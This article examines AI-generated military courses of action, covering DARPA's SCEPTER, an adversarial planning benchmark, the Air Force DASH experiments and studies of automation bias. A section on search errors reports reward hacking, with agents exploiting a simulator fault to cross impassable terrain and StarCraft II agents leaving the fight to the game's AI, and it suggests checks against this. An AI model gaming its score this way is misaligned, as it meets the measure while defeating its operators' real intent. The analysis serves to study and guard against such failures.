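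The most ambitious public attempt at the problem is SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. The word "engine" refers to chess engines, which look ahead through a tree of possible moves, following the branches that seem likely to win and trimming the rest. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) quotes Aaron Kofford, then a DARPA programme manager, on why this does not transfer directly to war. Chess allows only a limited, clearly defined set of moves at each turn, while a military force has endless things it could do next, so somebody has to narrow the possibilities first.

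DARPA paid three organisations to try different ways of doing so:

- **Charles River Analytics** combined human rules of thumb with machine learning, so that each could improve the other. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Charles River Analytics to develop machine-generated battle planning* puts this contract at $9.9 million.
- **Parallax Advanced Research** asked military experts to draw flowcharts of events and the plausible responses to each. One chart, by a retired Air Force master sergeant, contained almost a thousand events. The experts put a positive or negative value on each situation, and a program then explored the paths again and again.
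- **BAE Systems**, which had an $8.3 million contract according to BAE Systems, set out to simulate the simulators. It would run a detailed military model, train a simpler one on the output and use the simpler one for the search.

Marco Pravia, BAE's chief scientist on the project, told Breaking Defense that expert humans would have to judge which details the company's approach could safely drop. In 2023, Kofford said the whole programme was still at the stage of asking whether it could possibly work.

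DARPA's *SCEPTER* page has since reported much faster exploration, at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. At those rates, a ten-day operation to seize the port would take between about 9 and 86 seconds to simulate. One simulator running all day could test between 1,000 and 10,000 plans. That is far more than any staff could test, but still a tiny fraction of 10¹³, so the speed helps only if the search is well directed.

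People can check only a small number of COAs, so the plan was to validate a few of the best through slower, more detailed simulators and human review. Kofford said that planning experts would ultimately decide whether the results were useful. DARPA's page gives no figures for what the experts decided or for how SCEPTER's plans compared with human ones. The page describes a search through military engagements, which puts the work at the tactical or operational level despite the word "strategic" in the programme's name. Other countries' programmes are no easier to assess. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature any of these systems are.

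In a 2025 *SBIR* notice, DARPA asked small businesses to propose simplified models that could evaluate courses of action 100,000 times faster than real time. Through its *DISCORD* (2026) programme, DARPA seeks a tactics engine that would combine detailed simulation with live sensor data to offer commanders a range of strategies instead of a single optimised one.

### Searching for the enemy's best reply

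A plan that does well against one enemy response may do badly against another. Here are invented chances of success for the two port plans against three responses:

| | Enemy defends the port | Enemy destroys the road bridges | Enemy mines the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overland advance** | 80% | 35% | 75% |
| **Sea landing** | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If the program tests only the first response, the overland advance wins by 80 to 60. If it assumes that the enemy will find the most damaging response, it compares the worst figure in each row and prefers the sea landing, by 50 to 35. In symbols, it chooses

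a* = arg maxₐ min_b V(a, b)

where *a* is the friendly plan, *b* is the enemy's reply and V is the value of the outcome. This is a cautious rule, perhaps too cautious if the enemy is unlikely to discover its best reply or lacks the means to carry it out. Army staffs use a rough version when they test a COA against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. The software version is expensive, since testing a thousand plans against sixteen replies each takes 16,000 runs.

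Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, examine what happens as the number of replies grows. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, contains 50 synthetic scenarios, including urban operations, maritime interdiction and a humanitarian evacuation. In each one the friendly side, Blue, has a fixed plan. The enemy side, Red, generates *k* plans at random and keeps the best. Every plan receives a quality score *q* between −1 and 1, and the benchmark calculates

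Blue's advantage = (q_Blue − q_Red + 2) ÷ 4

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good. The averages were:

| Replies Red samples (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | .516 | .498 | .490 | .485 | .479 |

Blue starts slightly ahead but falls slightly behind when Red has a second reply. A separate and very simplified combat calculation gave a similar result. Blue won 92 per cent of the scenarios when Red had one reply and 82 per cent when it had eight.

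This is a small synthetic test of random-sampling policies, with no real planners or validated combat model. The direction of the result was nearly inevitable, because if Red keeps the best of its draws, more draws can't make its result worse. The benchmark also scores each side's plan separately, so Red gains by finding a better plan of its own, which need not exploit a weakness in Blue's. A real enemy that studied Blue's plan might gain much more than these figures suggest, or less if it had few options. Even so, a claim that a course of action "wins" means little until the staff knows how many enemy replies the program tried and how it generated them.

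Vidra and colleagues also tested a version in which five specialised Blue programs proposed plans, Red programs attacked them and Blue revised the two most promising. Blue's advantage was .509, compared with .485 when Red chose from eight replies to the fixed plan. But Red had only four replies to each plan in the new version, and Blue's win rate stayed at 82 per cent.

### Setting the weights

The quality score in COA-Bench is a typical scoring function:

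q = w_e·e − w_c·c − w_r·r

Here *e* is the plan's effectiveness, *c* its cost and *r* its risk, and the three weights determine how much each one counts. The defaults are .5, .3 and .2. Suppose a search has found two plans that cost the same. Plan A is more effective and plan B is safer:

| | e | c | r | q with weights .5, .3, .2 | q with weights .4, .3, .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | .9 | .3 | .5 | **.26** | .12 |
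| **Plan B** | .7 | .3 | .1 | .24 | **.16** |

With the default weights, plan A scores .5 × .9 − .3 × .3 − .2 × .5 = .45 − .09 − .10 = .26 and narrowly beats plan B. Moving a tenth of the total weight from effectiveness to risk puts plan B ahead. The gap between the plans is q_A − q_B = .2w_e − .4w_r, so plan A wins whenever effectiveness has more than twice the weight of risk.

No simulation can determine that ratio, just as none can determine how bad a wider war would be in the port example. Setting the weights is therefore a human value judgement, and the staff has to make it before the search. A commander who sees only the top five of ten thousand plans may never see a plan like B. If an engineer set the weights to convenient defaults, the engineer has made part of the commander's decision.

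Simple point systems contain the same kind of judgement, though it is easier to miss. In the COA-GPT experiment, losing a friendly unit subtracted as many points as destroying an enemy unit added. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost earned 10 points, while one that stayed put and survived earned nothing. Few commanders would accept that trade-off without asking what the crossing was for. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study of mission planning with reinforcement learning, Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that reward functions can change an AI's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, so designers must take care that these functions capture risk and intent.

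One way to postpone the judgement is to keep every plan that no other plan beats on all the criteria, known as the Pareto set. Plans A and B would both stay in, since A is more effective and B is less risky. In COA-Bench, an average of about two of Red's eight sampled plans were in this set. A person can then weigh the remaining plans against each other. Someone still has to choose the criteria, though, and some things are hard to quantify, such as escalation, whose meaning depends on how the governments involved see it.

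### How a search exploits errors

Any simulator is wrong about some things, so a plan's score is its real value plus an error:

score(a) = V(a) + error(a)

A search that picks the highest-scoring plan favours both good plans and plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose every available plan is really worth 50 points, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10. The best of three plans will score about 58 on average, and the best of ten thousand will score nearly 89. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually weaker in practice, but a high score from a large search is still less trustworthy than the same score from a small one.

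Faults that follow a pattern are worse, because a learning program can find one and build its whole approach around it. In work by Goecks and colleagues, an agent exploited a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain, where real vehicles would have had to stop. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, *StarCraft II* agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, so that the game's built-in AI would do the fighting for them. Neither program broke a rule that the software enforced.

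Researchers call this reward hacking when the loophole is in the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, and adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. Using a language model does not remove the problem, and Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models can make these failures worse. A model has little opportunity to exploit a fault if it drafts three plans and never sees their scores, but it has plenty if it revises its plans over thousands of runs.

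Simplified models that run faster than the original simulators add another layer of error. DARPA (2025) told applicants that it would measure the accuracy of its simplified models against the data or simulators used to build them. This is a sensible way to check that a model matches its source, but it will not catch errors copied from the source, such as letting tanks cross a marsh that would stop them in reality.

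Some of the checks take fairly little effort. Developers can record the results they care about, such as fuel used or units lost, separately from the score, and look for plans in which the score rises while those results get worse. They can try to reproduce a suspicious success with a simple scripted plan, which helps to show whether it comes from a flaw in the simulator. They can also change an input that ought to matter and see whether the plans change. Vidra and colleagues tried this with the setting that described how each scenario was framed, and the plans stayed the same because their software stored the setting but never used it. In a headquarters, a setting like that might have held a political restraint, which the software would then have ignored.

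The most useful check is probably to rerun the best plans in a different and more detailed simulator, as SCEPTER was meant to do. This catches many errors peculiar to the fast model, but not errors caused by something both simulators leave out. For example, if neither represents the neutral neighbour's government, the shortcut across its territory will score well in both.

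## How machine-made plans compared with those of human planners

A machine that scores highly in a simulator could still write worse plans than trained officers would. The best-known figures comparing the two come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since 2025. In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of human plans.

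### Which decisions the experiments tested

The experiments are based on the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which the Air Force developed in 2022. It breaks the work of directing forces into 52 decisions and records what information each one needs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the decisions fall under battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management.

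Each DASH experiment in 2025 tested one of the 13 decisions in battle management. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight and may have only minutes to deal with a new target or a damaged airbase. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), an Air Force speaker describes a separate model for battle planning, with 12 decisions of its own. The DASH results therefore concern quick tactical decisions rather than the work of a headquarters that spends days planning how to seize a port.

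| Experiment | Date | What the software had to do | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH-1** | April 2025 | Recommend what to do about something the crew has found | 4 companies, 1 military team | US and Canadian |
| **DASH-2** | July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | 6 companies, 1 military team | US Air Force |
| **DASH-3** | September 2025 | Generate courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military team | US, Canadian and British |
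| **MASH** | May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
| **Latest DASH** | July 2026 | Position forces and keep them supplied | Several companies | US Air Force and Space Force |

These dates follow the Air Force's captioned photographs. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts DASH-2 in September and DASH-3 in December.

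DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes events in which battle managers first go through a scenario with their usual tools while developers watch, which gives the Air Force a baseline. The developers then spend two weeks writing software for the one decision being studied. They test it in repeated simulations and revise it in response to the operators' comments. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the events, said the aim was to show that the process had improved, not that one vendor was better than another.

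This is a good way to develop software, but it complicates the comparison between people and machines. By the time the operators use the finished tools, they have practised on similar problems for up to two weeks, and they might have become faster even without them. A cleaner trial would have a second group practise for two weeks with their old tools. No such group appears in the Air Force's public accounts.

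### DASH-1 and the sevenfold speed-up

The first experiment concerned what the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". When a crew finds something, such as an unidentified ship, it has to work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. These might include attack, rescue or resupply. The software had to recommend actions within limits such as the rules of engagement.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the operators went through one combat scenario conventionally and then a similar one with AI. The main results are in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), a release from an Air Force public affairs office. People working with the software took, on average, one seventh as long to make decisions as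 they had without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

The release gives only ratios. A sevenfold improvement could mean a decision took one minute instead of seven, or ten seconds instead of 70, and "on par with human error" could describe two low error rates or two high ones. The Air Force called these results an initial analysis.

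### DASH-2 and its subtle faults

In DASH-2, the software had to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. This can be complicated because a crew may need different weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three COAs, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out from this that the software was 400 times faster, by comparing the number of plans per second:

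(10 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 960) = 400

The waiting time fell by less than that, from 960 seconds to eight, a factor of 120. Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. If people took 16 minutes, the software would have taken one. An airman who took part remembered people taking about ten minutes. The software was clearly much faster, but the size of the gap depends on who is describing it and what they count.

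Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Each solution was a proposed match between a target and the forces to deal with it, which is much narrower than a plan to take a port.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy on par with people's. It also reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one vendor's recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Matching the human error rate is less reassuring when the software produces so many more plans. At 70 per cent validity, a list of 6,000 solutions contains 1,800 bad ones, and at 90 per cent it still contains 600. If a human team proposes three plans at 70 per cent validity, about one will be bad, and the team can probably discuss all three.

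The faults were also hard to see. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Such a plan would look fine to anyone who didn't know the weapon or hadn't checked the forecast. Finney traced some of the wrong answers in the DASH events to the Air Force's failure to give the software any weather variables. A battle manager would consider the weather without being told to. A gap in a mission analysis causes the same problem on a larger scale.

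DASH-2 also produced some of the better evidence for letting machines search for options. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force battle managers seldom use. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting an aircrew in danger. But he said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. Crews may therefore be least able to check the suggestions they would not have thought of themselves.

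### DASH-3 and the headline comparison

DASH-3 moved on to generating whole courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

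Henley gives the official figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best software. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

The same release gives the machine's time as "tens of seconds", "under one minute" and "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. The last figure implies that the fastest tool took 1.9 minutes if it means 90 per cent less time, or ten minutes if it means 1.9 times the speed, neither of which is under one minute. The figures may come from different tools or different problems, but Henley does not say so. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about a minute or two, and possibly less.

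Weather had caused trouble for the software before, and the simulation still did not fully include it. Organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed, so the tools may not have had to handle the kind of detail that Claude had complained about in DASH-2. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, found that the tools saved time and said some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not finished.

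### How fair the comparison was

Ohlund himself gave many of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour and deliberately put them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and jamming. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Senior operators also took part, according to SIGNAL Media, so inexperience is only part of the explanation.

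The operators also had to work with unfamiliar data. Real performance figures for weapons are classified, and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified substitutes. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Many people were overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained all of it.

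The test still has some value, because wars also produce unfamiliar problems that people have to solve while tired and frightened. A program that can keep 20 pages of missile data in memory has a real advantage in those conditions. But the 48 per cent figure comes from people working outside their speciality, under pressure for an hour and with substitute data. It does not measure how well a practised joint staff would handle a problem it had trained for.

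The software had help that the people did not. The developers of the best tool had put all the data into one consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing for the program. They deserve some of the credit for the 97 per cent, and the machine's time does not include their work. If the preparation took ten hours and served 20 problems, for example, it would add half an hour to each, which is longer than the 19 minutes people needed for the whole task. In a real crisis, the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep preparing it.

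The comparison also sets the best tool, at 97 per cent, against people in general, at 48 per cent. Picking the best of several tools inflates the figure, much as picking the highest-scoring plan from a search does. If seven tools all had a true viability rate of 80 per cent and the Air Force scored 20 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would be expected to reach about 91 per cent through luck alone. This effect can't explain a gap as large as the one in DASH-3, but it could explain a fair part of the difference between the best tool and a typical one. Henley gives no figures for the other tools or for the best human crew.

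She also doesn't say how many plans each percentage is based on. If the people produced 25 plans and 12 were viable, the margin of error would run from about 30 to 67 per cent. With 250 plans, it would be much narrower. She doesn't explain who judged the plans, what standard they used, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. These details matter because the Air Force both runs the programme and assessed the results.

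DASH-3 supports the fairly modest claim that, when people have defined a tactical problem and cleaned up the data, good software can fit together ranges, fuel and timings faster than people new to the problem, and probably with fewer mistakes. That would be useful to many headquarters. However, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and Ohlund did not present any of them as a replacement for planners.

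### What viability leaves out

The software accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces to send, according to Ohlund, but a plan that does well on all of these can still be unwise.

If the disabled ship were drifting near a neutral country, one plan might be to jam that country's coastal radar while fighters from an ally's airfield circle overhead. The plan is viable if the aircraft have enough fuel and the jammer has enough power, and it could count towards a viability score of 97 per cent. But the neutral country may treat the jamming as an attack, the ally may refuse to let fighters use its airfield for this purpose, and a lawyer may object to the whole plan. The viability score would be the same either way, so an officer would have to raise each of these points separately.

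Developers can build in some limits as rules, as the DASH-1 teams had to do with the rules of engagement, but a rule for an ally's likely reaction to an unforeseen situation is much harder to write.

Generating COAs is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's own model sets out for battle management. Ohlund called it "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". Each decision feeds into the next. If all 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and nobody corrected them, the chance of getting through the whole sequence without a mistake would be

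0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. Real errors are not independent, and people would catch some of them. Still, a high score on one step is a poor guide to how well the whole process would work.

### Joining the tools together in MASH

In May 2026 the Air Force tried three of the steps in sequence during a two-week experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the forces that could do it, and the last added the support those forces would need throughout the mission (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

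DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that each simulation used tools from three different companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory had written an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between the tools. Operators saw the same screen whichever company's software was running. This design is useful because the Air Force could replace one tool without replacing the others, but it doesn't show whether errors built up as data passed from one tool to the next.

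Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results. Neither account gives a viability or error rate. The only performance figure comes from Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team used the software to complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. This is one crew's experience, and the crew had an extra week of practice.

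Sochia's figure has one advantage over the eight seconds from DASH-2, in that it counts tasks that people and software finished together. So does the sevenfold improvement in DASH-1. Both are far below 400-fold, as one would expect if the software drafts plans almost instantly but people still need time to read and approve them. A list of thousands of plans would take them far longer.

Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of the plans during the second week. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments, so some of the improvement may be specific to those operators and that scenario. A test with a new crew and scenario would show how much of it remains.

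### The latest DASH

The next experiment covered problems that are harder to score. The laboratory asked for software that could position forces and keep them ready, and offered each company at most $36,000, according to Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026), a repost of the call for bids. G2Xchange, another contracting site, lists the tasks as finding gaps, evaluating trade-offs and assessing the enemy's counter-moves. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists reviewing the experiment on 22 July 2026.

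The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, followed in September. It describes a crew led by a member of the Space Force and a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed as events unfolded. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. He wanted operators to face ambiguous problems and weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer".

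The laboratory's software measured performance during both the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools, so the Air Force has the data to compare them, but Henley's account contains no figures for speed, viability or errors. For problems like these, a viability rate would be less informative than how often a crew noticed that a change in the rules had prohibited the software's top-ranked plan.

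## How people review more options than they can read

Software that drafts hundreds of options in an hour gives officers far more than they have time to read. If it drafts 300 options for each of 20 problems, as in DASH-2, and 70 per cent are valid, each list contains 210 valid options and 90 faulty ones. At one minute per option, an officer needs five hours to review one list and 100 hours to review all 20.

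Suppose also that the officer misses one fault in five and never rejects a valid option. The officer then approves 228 options, of which 18, or about 8 per cent, are faulty. In general, the faulty share after review is

m(1 − v) ÷ [v + m(1 − v)]

where *v* is the share of options that were valid to begin with and *m* is the share of faults the reviewer misses. The review is worth doing, since it cuts the faulty share from 30 per cent to 8. But the officer runs a higher risk by simply taking the highest-ranked option that passed, because a large search tends to push overrated plans towards the top.

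Better software helps, though probably by less than the formula implies. If 97 per cent of the options were valid and the miss rate stayed the same, only 0.6 per cent of the approved options would be faulty. But people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review that found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the miss rate tripled to 60 per cent, 1.8 per cent of the approved options would be faulty. That is still much better than 8 per cent, but each remaining fault would be three times as likely to get through.

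Officers in a hurry may spend less than a minute on each option. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) recounts claims by newspapers' intelligence sources that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation before approving it. At that speed, 300 options would take 100 minutes. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong. They say the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes two effects that this dispute tends to conflate. A decision aid changes how people respond to each recommendation, and it increases the number of recommendations they have to deal with.

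### Cutting the list down

In practice, a staff would have software shorten the list before anyone read it, usually starting with a filter that removes plans the force could not carry out. A perfect filter would cut the 300 options to 210 and save the officer an hour and a half.

It would also remove a plan that seizes the port but needs one more tanker aircraft than the task force has, even if the commander could get another by asking. If a filter removes every plan that flies over the neutral neighbour, the commander can't see how much overflight would gain, and so can't tell whether to ask diplomats to negotiate for it. A separate list of near misses, showing the one limit each plan broke, would give the commander these choices back.

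War on the Rocks (2026) calls this kind of problem the triage trap. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it, whereas in the triage trap the machine has discarded the other targets before the commander looks. The article attributes the trap to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation. That seems fair, though an interface that shows the discarded options would make the problem easier to notice.

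The software can then group similar plans. Of the 210 that remain, perhaps 150 are overland advances that differ only in when each unit sets off. The program compares the plans' units, routes and timings, groups those that are close, and shows one example from each group. If there are eight groups, an officer can easily compare the examples. But two overland plans may share 95 per cent of their route while only one of them crosses the neighbour's border. The program would put them in the same group, although a diplomat would consider them completely different.

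Next, the software can show the trade-offs by keeping only the Pareto set, the plans that no other plan beats on every criterion. On a graph, these plans form a line or surface called the Pareto front. With invented figures for the port:

| Plan | Days to take the port | Expected casualties | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overland, across the neighbour's territory** | 6 | 70 | Yes |
| **Overland, by the main road** | 8 | 80 | No |
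| **Sea landing** | 9 | 45 | Yes |
| **Sea landing after a long bombardment** | 10 | 50 | No |

The shortcut across the neighbour's territory beats the main road on both criteria, so an officer who sees only the front chooses between the shortcut and the sea landing. If the officer rules out the shortcut for political reasons, the main road joins the front, because it is a day faster than the landing. But the software has already hidden the main road, so the landing looks like the only plan left. The software should recalculate the front whenever a person rejects a plan.

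Adding a criterion for neutral territory would also keep the main road among the options shown, but every extra criterion makes the front longer. If the plans' scores on each criterion were unrelated to their scores on the others, about 6 of the 210 plans would be on the front with two criteria, 18 with three, 40 with four and 69 with five. A staff that tried to measure everything it cared about would soon again have more plans than it could read.

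### Explanations and counterarguments

Once the list is short enough, the officer may ask why the software recommends a particular plan. A good explanation can expose a mistaken assumption, but it can also distract the officer from how narrowly the plan beat the next one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that systems commonly generate an explanation after the answer, to justify it.

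The same study controlled how often the AI was correct, and compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the answer. This control matters because if the AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything it produces will also be nearly always right, and any style of explanation will look helpful. A vendor's demonstration with mostly sound plans is therefore a poor test of whether the explanations help officers catch the unsound ones.

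*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional planning software on problems written in a formal planning language. The language model's explanations made people better at judging whether a plan was correct, but had little effect on how much they trusted the planner. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust, but did not make people significantly better at judging them. An officer who asks a model for changes may therefore feel surer of a plan without being any better at spotting its flaws.

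The officer can also ask the software for the strongest case against its recommendation. This takes little effort and gives the officer something to argue with. But a program that uses the same simulator to criticise the plan will miss whatever the simulator leaves out, and language models are much better at finding errors in a document than omissions from it. A fluent objection about fuel might even reassure the officer that someone has tested the plan properly, when neither the plan nor the objection mentions the neighbour. A specific request will probably work better, such as asking which single assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and what evidence supports it.

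### Whether people improve the result

All this effort rests on the assumption that a person reviewing a machine's output makes the result better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports results in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

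| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| **Combination against people alone** | +0.64 |
| **Combination against whichever was better alone** | −0.23 |
| **The same, when people were better than the AI** | +0.46 |
| **The same, when the AI was better than people** | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

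The effect also depended on the kind of task. Combining people with AI reduced performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). It improved performance a little when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An officer who picks a course of action from a machine's list is doing the first kind of task. Drafting a plan with the software would be closer to the second. Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation and showing them the AI's confidence, made no significant difference on average.

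If this pattern carries over to planning, officers should be wary of overruling good software on fuel, ranges and timings, where the best tool in DASH-3 did much better than the operators. They would add more by considering things the software did not score. But the experiments can't confirm that this works, because they scored people and machines on the same measure, such as accuracy. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was +0.22, with a margin of error from −0.42 to +0.87, which leaves open whether dividing the work helps.

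Most of the AI in the sample is also older and much less capable than a 2026 language model, which would tend to do better alone on more tasks. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the more relevant figure is how much better people do with AI than without it.

### How soldiers respond to a machine's advice

Soldiers might behave differently from the doctors, students and online workers in that sample. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) began with the general public. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then gave participants advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

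People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after seeing its advice. This rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

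In 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

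The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. An interface could therefore show a planning tool's record on similar problems next to its recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials. That figure may be too high, because the count seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. According to the paper, the analysis kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, would give about 524 trials before any were excluded, and the analysis has 516.

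The comparison has other weaknesses. AI became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys, and cadets differ from the public in more than training. Everyone also gave an answer before seeing the advice. Answering first probably protects people from automation bias, so the results may understate that bias in reviewers who begin with the machine's list.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. The stranger sometimes carried a rifle and sometimes a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels in the style of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had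 a detectable effect on the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets relied on what they could see. A sample of 81 could easily miss a small effect, but the result suggests that people rely less on a machine when they can check its claim by looking. Officers reviewing plans for a future battle can't check them that way, so they probably depend on the software more than these cadets did.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest of the recent military studies. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They were especially reluctant when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.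 Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't just approve whatever appears on the screen. It is weaker evidence about how they behave after months of war, when nobody is studying them and hundreds of recommendations are waiting. Making people less averse to advice also helps only if the advice is sound.

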